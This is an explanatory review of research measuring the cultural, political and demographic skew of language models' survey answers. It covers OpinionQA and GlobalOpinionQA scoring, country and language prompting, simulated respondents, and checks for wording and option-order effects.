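# Whose opinions language models reflect: how cultural and demographic skew is measured, checked and traced

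## Comparing a model's answers with those of groups in one country

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask these models factual questions and also questions of opinion, such as whether guns are too easy to buy or whether society loses something when fewer people belong to a church. The answers tend to resemble those of some groups more than others. If the resemblance is systematic, the model has a *skew*. Since 2023, researchers have measured skews by giving models the questionnaires that pollsters give to people.

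When researchers say that a model "reflects" a group's opinions, they mean only that its answers resemble the group's, which implies nothing about whether the model believes anything. Political scientists similarly use voting records to place senators between left and right without knowing what they privately believe. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models and uses "ideology" as shorthand for a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions. Resemblance also does not show where the answers came from, since a model could match the views of retired Catholics even if no retired Catholic wrote any of its training data.

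A developer first trains a *base model* only to predict text, using a very large amount of it, much of it from the internet. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since either is a plausible continuation. The developer then turns the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which usually has two stages: *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and *preference tuning*, in which it learns from judgements of which answer is better.

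OpenAI described both stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a *reward model* to predict those rankings and used its scores to train the assistant. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one without a separate reward model. All of these methods depend on material in which some groups' opinions may outnumber others', an imbalance that post-training can enlarge, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

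Psychology had a problem with unrepresentative samples well before chatbots. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) gave the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) to the societies that supplied most of the field's experimental subjects. They cited a count of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's people. On many tests, these subjects were outliers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not fooled. The review set personal values aside because nobody had assumed that those were the same everywhere. It still gives a reason to care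 if a model's answers sound American, because they resemble the answers of people who are unusual by world standards.

Americans also disagree with one another, and the first large study of the question stayed inside the United States.

### How OpinionQA turns a poll into a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns and driverless cars to marriage and privacy. Each poll had between 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. Pew records respondents' age, income, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could calculate the share of answers each option received, called an *opinion distribution*, for the US public as a whole and for each of 60 groups. Where Pew supplied weights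 to correct for an unbalanced sample, the researchers used them.

To get a distribution of answers rather than a single reply, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each option. They gave the model the question with its options lettered, followed by the word "Answer", and recorded the probability that each letter would come next. They then dropped the "refused" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. For a question about whether easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, one model gave log probabilities of −0.6 to "a great deal", −0.8 to "a fair amount", and below −13 to the other two options. Exponentiating and rescaling these gives about 55%, 45%, and almost zero for the other two.

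The rescaling discards the probability a model puts on continuations that are not option letters. This may be much of the total, though for every model the letters together carried at least about 30% on average. The researchers compared refusals separately and found them rare, as low as 1 or 2% in the models that developers had trained to avoid taking sides.

In the gun example, the prompt first told the model to answer as a Democrat. For their main results, the researchers used *default prompting*, which gives the model the question without indicating whose view is wanted.

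The next step is to measure how far apart two distributions are. Most survey options have an order, which common measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence ignore. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", and one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" while another puts it all on "not at all", both models are equally wrong under a measure that ignores order. Santurkar and colleagues chose the *1-Wasserstein distance*, with the options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This distance is the least total movement (the share moved times the number of steps) needed to turn one distribution into the other. The first model is then 1 step from the group and the second is 3. A middle option that comes last in the list, such as "neither", gets the average of the other numbers.

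With N options the greatest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for one question is

match score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. (Santurkar and colleagues call it alignment, or representativeness when the model answers by default.)

An invented question with four ordered options shows what the number can and cannot pick up.

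| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from the people | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Model A | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.753 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.750 |

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the people's and the model's running totals, adding the shares from left to right. The people's totals after each of the first three options are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. Model A's are 0.99, 1 and 1, so the gaps are 0.49, 0.20 and 0.05, which sum to 0.74. Model B's are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the gaps are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to 0.75.

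Model A gives the most popular answer nearly every time, so it leaves out the views of half the population. Model B in effect picks at random, with each option equally likely. Their match scores differ by only about 0.003 because their average answers miss the people's average by almost the same amount in opposite directions. A match score alone therefore doesn't show how a model's answers differ from people's, and readers also need to see the distributions.

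### Which Americans the models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the newest of which was text-davinci-003, from late 2022. Some were base models, such as OpenAI's davinci. The others, called "feedback-tuned" here, had also been trained on human examples or judgements.

Each of the 60 human groups matched the American public better than any of the nine models did. Each group is part of the public, which improves its match slightly, but this hardly helps a small group like Mormons. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's more recent feedback-tuned models did worse than its base models, even though this kind of training is meant to bring models closer to what people want.

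The base models all resembled roughly the same groups: people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this may be because they all learned from similar snapshots of the internet. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to respondents who were liberal, high-income or well educated, and to those who were not religious or belonged to smaller faiths other than Buddhism, Islam and Hinduism. AI21's feedback-tuned model stayed like the base models. Tuning alone therefore does not seem to be enough to produce the liberal and educated skew, which must also depend on how a particular company did the tuning.

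People over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services had low similarity scores with all the models, both base and tuned. However, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that such rankings mostly follow how evenly a group's own answers are spread over the options.

text-davinci-003 scored low overall because, on most questions, it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, much like model A in the table. Real groups are never that unanimous, even on guns. To see which groups' most common answers the model was giving, the researchers sharpened each human distribution until nearly all of it was on the most common option, then compared again. This time text-davinci-003 closely matched liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, roughly a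 caricature of Democrats' opinion. The same step also separates the two invented models. Compared with the people's most common answer alone, model A scores 0.997 and model B scores 0.5.

This affects how to read other studies, because many of them record only one answer per question. The tests listed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) had already placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left of a popular online political quiz by January and February 2023, before that year's polling work found a left lean. Those tests could show which side a model's answers fell on, but not whether the answers varied nearly as much as those of people on that side.

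The political lean found in models from 2022 also appears in a later one. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, applied the OpinionQA score to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and got 0.717 for liberals, 0.660 for conservatives and 0.688 for all respondents. The difference between liberals and conservatives is small, equal to about a sixth of one step along the answer scale if every question had four options.

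Aldahoul and colleagues got a more striking result with a different method. In a version of their study that includes models from 2026, they asked 43 models 46 policy questions from a large US election survey and placed models and voters on a single axis from Democratic to Republican. Every model landed on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative ones, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The models answered each question with one word, so the result is closer to the comparison with favourite answers than to the match score, and it probably makes the models look more partisan than full distributions would. The result also depends on the comparison group, since the same collection of models looked fairly moderate when compared with members of Congress on the main party dimension.

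### The comparison with OpenAI's raters

OpenAI's tuned models may resemble educated liberals because of who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups these models matched best were similar to those contractors, as OpenAI had described them. Of the 19 contractors who filled in a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had at least an undergraduate degree, and none was 65 or older. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

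The parallel is suggestive, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that the data and the workers behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public, so the agreement does not show that the models' opinions came from the raters.

There are further reasons to be cautious about attributing the models' skew to their raters. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but its published results don't include politics or income, two of the traits on which the models' skew was clearest. Most of the raters were not American, while the scores compare models only with Americans. Base models, which had not been trained on raters' judgments, also matched older people poorly, so a shortage of older raters cannot fully explain that mismatch.

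People other than the raters also influenced the result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions about hard cases, and selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgements. Customers supplied many of the prompts, and the first customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Even if the skew did enter during tuning, any of these people might have introduced it.

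### Asking the model to answer as someone else

A poor default match might not matter much if users could get another point of view by asking for it. Santurkar and colleagues tested this approach, called *persona prompting*, with 22 groups on 500 questions where the groups often disagree. They conveyed the persona in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to answer like a member of the group. For each question they counted whichever of the three worked best, which is generous because a real user would not know in advance which to choose.

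Persona prompting brought most models modestly closer to the groups' opinions. The gain tended to be similar for all groups, so the gaps in how well models matched them remained. In a policy brief on the study, Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a model that matches liberals better than conservatives. Persona prompting moves it somewhat closer to both groups, but it still matches liberals better.

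Newer models have not fully fixed this problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol a varied pool of American personas and compared the answers with Pew results. On three of five questions, 97 to 100% of the personas chose the same option, even though they should have disagreed. Answers from text-davinci-003 were similarly narrow four years earlier.

Models do better when they describe a group's opinions instead of acting them out. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked models to state in words how a group's answers divide. Claude 3.5 scored between 92.1 and 92.6 out of 100 for every age group, including people over 65. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, scored 68.9 for people under 30 and 62.1 for those over 65. The stronger model, at least, can report older Americans' answers well, so a lack of information about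 their opinions is not what keeps it from giving similar answers when nobody has mentioned them.

### Different groups on different topics

An average over 1,498 questions can also hide a lot of variation between topics. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and checked how often the group a model matched best overall was also the group it matched best on each topic. The agreement was fairly low. The clearest example is religion, where text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, liberal in most other respects, were closest to conservatives. Only 12 of the questions concern religion, so this result is based on little data.

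The general pattern has held up better. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate overall positions often combine strongly partisan positions on individual issues. For example, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on policing. Someone who wants to know how a model answers questions about policing would learn little from its overall position and might be misled by it.

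### Why a higher score is not the goal

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers against treating it as a benchmark to optimize for. No model can match every group perfectly, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns and a single distribution of answers cannot equal both of theirs. Even a perfect match with one group may be undesirable, since a faithful copy of its opinions includes its prejudices. Better persona prompting also carries a risk, because a model that readily adopts the user's side could deepen polarization.

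The match score can also rise without any new information about the people in the poll. Mixing models A and B from the table in equal parts raises it from about 0.75 to 0.92, because an overconfident model becomes less confident. A developer who trained only for the score might get most of the available gain this way and leave the neglected groups about as poorly represented as before.

OpinionQA's questions are multiple-choice, while most people talk to assistants in free text, and Santurkar and colleagues left open how well the results apply to free-text answers. All the questions are in English and all the respondents live in the United States, so a model could match the American public perfectly and still differ widely from the views of most of the world.

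## Comparing a model's answers with those of different countries

Researchers who compare a model's answers with those of several countries must choose which international survey to use, which language to ask the model in, and whether to tell it whose view to give. Each choice can change which countries' answers are closest to the model's.

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which has surveyed national samples about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Its latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Its questions don't mean exactly the same thing in every language, even though it was designed for comparison. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) gives the example of a question about "having casual sex", which refers to sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside marriage in the Arabic one. Part of the gap between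 Germans' and Egyptians' answers may therefore come from the wording.

### Which countries come out closest

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the OpinionQA approach to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. An average over all the questions therefore mostly reflects the topics that Pew chose.

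They tested a single model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that uses a list of written principles to guide training. Most of the model's training text was in English and most of its human feedback came from North Americans, although some of the principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

As in OpinionQA, the researchers compared the model's opinion distribution with people's, here country by country. Their similarity score is

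similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance

To calculate this distance, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each diverges from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two divergences. Unlike the match score, the distance ignores the order of the options.

With default prompting, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even these countries' answers could be very different from the model's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of only 1.35%, although 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Assuming everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity on this question is about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia (using base-2 logarithms, which make the greatest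 possible distance 1).

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT, using the World Values Survey answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question, about as many as a national sample provides, and had 262 variables after cleaning the data. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

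For their main result, they first correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables, to measure how well GPT reproduces that nation's pattern of answers. They then compared these correlations with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with both measures, the correlation was r = −.70, so resemblance to GPT tends to fall as cultural distance from the United States grows. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = .49).

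Wealth predicted resemblance to GPT at least as well. Resemblance had a correlation of .85 with both income per head and the United Nations' Human Development Index, and of .69 with the share of people who use the internet. Rich countries with widespread internet use also tend to be culturally close to the United States, so these correlations can't show which factor explains the resemblance.

### How GPT can be an outlier and still have WEIRD neighbours

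Atari and colleagues report both that GPT is an outlier among human populations and that it is closest to WEIRD ones. These findings are compatible because a point far outside a crowd still has a nearest neighbour in it. Suppose that two numbers describe each population's answers. The first varies a lot between countries: GPT is at 0, the United States at 1 and Ethiopia at 5. The second hardly varies between countries, so both are at 0, but GPT is at 4. (All these values are invented.) The straight-line distances are then:

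| | Distance |
|---|---|
| GPT to the United States | √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 |
| GPT to Ethiopia | √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 |
| The United States to Ethiopia | 4 |

GPT's answers can be closer to Americans' than to any other nation's and still differ substantially from them. For example, GPT could be closer to the United States than to Ethiopia, while the United States is slightly closer to Ethiopia than to GPT. The real data showed a similar pattern. When the researchers reduced the answers to the dimensions on which they vary most, GPT was close to WEIRD countries on the first two but far from every nation on the third and fourth.

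The same study also used two psychological tasks. In the triad task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that are most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices over 20 such triads were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human participants took the test on a website, so they may not represent their countries as well as the survey's samples do.

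The other task asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". WEIRD people tend to mention personal qualities, such as being hard-working, while others more often mention family ties and social roles. The researchers asked GPT how "an average person" might complete the sentences, and it mostly listed personal qualities. The task measures how GPT describes people in general, and its description resembled WEIRD people, although most of the world is not WEIRD.

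The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values, using their average answers to ten survey questions. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, extended to newer models in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put these questions to five versions of GPT and added the models to a map of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was very close to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. They differed more from one another on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend over time.

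Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being" or something similar, so their prompting was not purely default. They averaged over ten such wordings for all but the oldest model. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a replication, also varied the tone of the prompts. An instruction like this is useful because, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found, models without one switch between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, since an AI needs none. But with the instruction, a model's position on the map may show what it takes an average human to be like, rather than the views it would express to a user who simply asked.

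### Telling the model which country to answer for

If a model's default answers are too Western, the simplest remedy is to name a country in the prompt. In their second experiment, Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a particular country would respond, and the answers moved towards that country's, some of them much too far. By default, the model gave a probability of only 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". When the prompt named Russia, this rose to 73.9%, and the model's output cited Russians' conservative views on sexuality as the reason. In the survey, about 31% of both Russians and Americans chose that answer. More Russians, 42.1%, said that it was acceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of just 0.5%. The model therefore favoured an answer that was not the most common one among Russians, on a question where a stereotype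 predicts a national difference that the survey did not find.

Tao and colleagues tried naming each of the 107 countries and territories in turn. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71.0% of them, GPT-4's to 77.6% and GPT-4-turbo's to 81.3%. The share of countries that improved is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. For GPT-3 the share was 80.4%, but its average distance from the countries fell only from 2.39 to 2.11, while GPT-4o's fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

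The average also combines large changes in both directions. With GPT-4o, the distance from Jordan shrank from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's answers were therefore closer to Finland's when it was prompted to answer as an average human being than when it was prompted to answer as one born and living in Finland. Naming a country can do little to improve a match that is already close, but that alone doesn't explain why the match would get so much worse. Taiwan, which was not close to begin with, also ended up further away.

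*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models whose weights anyone can download. As before, naming a country in the prompt corrected part of the skew. Using software to search for better prompts improved the average further, but the models' answers still matched some countries poorly, so a developer serving a particular country would need to check that country's result.

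How a prompt introduces the country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts on 101 World Values Survey questions, in seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the prompt made the match worse.

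| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Says the user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Asks the model to answer as a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Asks the model to predict how such a person would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

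Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did equally well when asked to play a part. This agrees with the finding on American groups that models describe opinions better than they act them out. Gemini's result is a little less reliable than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

The gains are modest, with GPT-5.4's best result removing about a fifth of the original distance. No model could have removed all of it, because each gave one answer per question and a single answer cannot match a divided population. Answers improved mainly on religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult, so a prompt that brings a model's answers about religion closer to those of Jordanians may do little for its answers about parliament.

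### Simulated respondents who agree too much

Some researchers want to use models to simulate a whole national sample, which requires a model to reproduce disagreement within the country as well as the average answer. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. When they placed Gemma 4's answers on the cultural map, the answers it gave as a typical human fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved its answers towards that country's position, but not far enough. When they sampled 2,000 simulated respondents for a country, many landed on exactly the same spot, while the real respondents were spread widely over the map.

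The researchers chose nine of their ten test countries from the edges of the map, where a model that stays near its default will make the largest errors. The errors they measured are therefore probably larger than they would be for a typical country. The lack of variety is harder to attribute to that choice, because it concerns differences among people within a country.

Their first remedy was to replace the country label with short descriptions of real people's values, based on individual respondents' answers to the questions behind the map. The model then answered other questions as each of these people. This reduced the error in average answers for most combinations of model and country, with the largest reductions for countries the models had matched poorly, such as Ghana. The simulated answers also varied more than before, but still less than people's answers.

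The second remedy widens the distribution directly. A common way to do this is to raise the model's *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities of its possible answers. On an ordered scale, this also drags the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues corrected for the drag by changing the probability p of each option, numbered r, to a new probability q:

q is proportional to p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

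A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β shifts it to restore the original average answer. Choosing T for each question based on the human answers to the other questions brought the spread much closer to that of real respondents. But the formula adds disagreement without using any information about who disagrees. Both remedies also start from survey answers, so they can extend an existing survey to new questions but are of little use for a country that nobody has surveyed.

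A model should also reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who considers family very important may also be more likely to want respect for authority. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this by prompting Phi-3 Mini to answer as members of ten groups, including Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners. Persona prompting brought most groups' answers closer to the survey's but made them less varied than the model's default answers. The researchers then checked which pairs of answers rise and fall together from group to group. The model's pattern had a correlation of only 0.158 with the real one, whereas two random halves of the human data had a correlation of 0.999. This result comes from one small model and ten groups, but it shows a failure that scores calculated one question at a time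 cannot detect.

### Asking in another language

A user in Istanbul is more likely to write in Turkish than to state a nationality, so in their third experiment Durmus and colleagues translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Translation did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, for example, the model still gave answers closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of people in Russia.

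One example suggests that the model had relevant knowledge about Turkey that asking in Turkish did not bring out. In Turkey, 57% of respondents said governments should be able to prevent people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model also said yes when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, but when asked the question in Turkish, it said no and defended free speech.

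Early tests using Hofstede's dimensions, which are country scores for traits such as individualism, had similar results. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) got different answers in different languages, but these answers did not align with the survey results.

Later evidence gives more support to prompting in the local language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, on ten countries where the World Values Survey had used a single language. They asked each model to estimate the percentage who would choose each option, and scored the estimates with OpinionQA's match score. Switching from English to the local language improved the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

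This contradicts the earlier experiment less directly than it seems to, because a model's answers can move towards those of Russians and still be nearer to those of Canadians. Durmus and colleagues looked at whether using Russian made the model's answers closest to those of Russians, while the later study looked at whether using the local language brought a model's answers closer to those of local people than they had been.

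For GPT-5, the newest model in the later study, naming a country also improved the match much more than using its language. For China, the match score rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the researchers asked in Chinese, to 0.895 when they named China in English, and to 0.898 when they did both. For Germany, asking in German made almost no difference. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models in 11 languages and also found that naming a culture helped more than using its language. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, both the Chinese and American models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

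In the table above, using the local language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Wedgwood and colleagues took only one answer per question, and they compared the answers in Arabic, for example, with those of Arabic speakers from several countries combined. Either choice could make a small improvement harder to see. On the present evidence, someone who wants a model to reflect a country's opinions should name the country rather than rely on its language.

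Language has a more consistent effect on what models say about governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. For GPT-3.5, human judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, according to a summary of the same title from CSMaP, the New York University centre to which some of the researchers belong.

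The pattern also appears outside China and in a much newer model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5 on the politics of 38 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less open a country's media, the more prompts in its language tended to produce answers favouring the people in power.

These audits compare a model's answers in two languages, not with a poll, so they don't show whether praise for the government in Chinese is closer than the English answer to what Chinese citizens tell interviewers. But their results do mean that a researcher who switches to the local language to find public opinion may partly be picking up the official line.

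## Checking whether the skew belongs to the model or to the questionnaire

The wording of a survey question affects people's answers, and it affects language models' answers even more. A model whose answers look closer to those of Swedes than Jordanians might therefore only be reacting to the wording. Researchers can check for this by rewording the questions, shuffling the answer options, and testing the model without a questionnaire. If the skew belongs to the model, it should appear each time.

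### Rewording and repeating the questions

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models the ten questions behind the cultural map. They wrote 30 versions of the instruction that comes before each question by combining ten descriptions of the respondent (such as an average human being or a typical person) with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also ran one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance element in a model's output, to show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

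For each model and question, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

Both spreads are standard deviations, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so the question can't reliably tell that model from the others. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it, and the highest was 5.56.

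Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map. That is about 12 times the distance between GPT-4o and its neighbor Finland (0.20) in the study by Tao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units.

Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model meant for Arabic speakers, refused questions about national pride. The table shows the positions of the other ten with the neutral tone. Higher numbers mean more self-expression on the first axis and more secular values on the second.

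| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
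| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

All ten models, from the noisiest to the steadiest, are in the self-expression half of the map, including the four Chinese ones (the three Qwens and Yi-6B). The friendly and combative tones moved the models further toward self-expression on average. The models vary widely on the other axis. The questions were all in English, so the Chinese models might have landed elsewhere if asked in Chinese.

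These results fit together because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, and a skew that all models share does not add to those differences. Suppose that on a ten-point question most countries average about 4, while every model averages about 8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models. If rewording and repetition add 0.5 of noise, the ratio is 2.5. Nobody could then tell which model scores highest, but all of them would still score far above most countries. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt differences between models, such as GPT-4o and Yi-6B, but it gives little reason to doubt that both differ from a country such as Jordan.

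A low ratio can also be misleading. The median ratio across models was only 0.57 for the question about homosexuality, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer changed in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt.

A fairer test of a national skew compares the shifts caused by question format with the differences between countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time. It took 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or changed whether the model replied with an option's number or its text. The resulting shifts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, were often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114.

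That is only about a third of a step between neighbouring options, but a study of national skew has to detect differences of that size. A ranking of the countries whose answers are closest to a model's is therefore hard to trust unless it comes from several formats. Khan and colleagues do not call such surveys invalid, and their test measured how far answers moved without showing that the Western lean disappears.

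### Shuffling the answer options

If a model tends to choose whatever is labelled "A", its apparent opinions depend on the order in which the answers are listed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models for this tendency, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, health insurance and work. These factual questions are useful for this test because the distribution of true answers varies widely from one question to the next. About half of Americans are women, but few people have given birth in the past year.

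The researchers asked each question with its options in many different orders and measured

A-bias = average probability of the letter "A" − 1 / number of options

Each answer gets the letter A equally often, so a model unaffected by order and labels would have an A-bias of zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

Averaging a model's answers over all the orders cancels this bias. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, including the one about giving birth. Post-training made the answers vary more from question to question, but didn't consistently bring them closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

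A model that splits its answers evenly can look skewed towards one group. If it always gives two options 50% each, its match score is 0.9 with a group that divides 60 to 40 and 0.6 with a group that divides 90 to 10. The first score is higher because the first group is more evenly divided. Both scores would stay the same if either group's majority switched sides, so they don't show which opinions the model favours.

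This is a serious problem for some of the OpinionQA results. Base models had seemed closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, compared with other income, ideology and religious groups in the polls, these groups spread their answers most evenly across the options. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, have the least even answers of any age or marital group. The models may therefore match older people poorly because older people agree with one another more, rather than because the training data contains too little of their writing. The researchers found the same relationship between evenly spread answers and a close match in the international surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA.

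It is less clear how far this applies to later models. Three of the most heavily trained models in the study, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 assistants, already departed from the pattern when the options were in their original order. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) chose the older GPT-3.5 Instruct partly because GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities rather than an even split.

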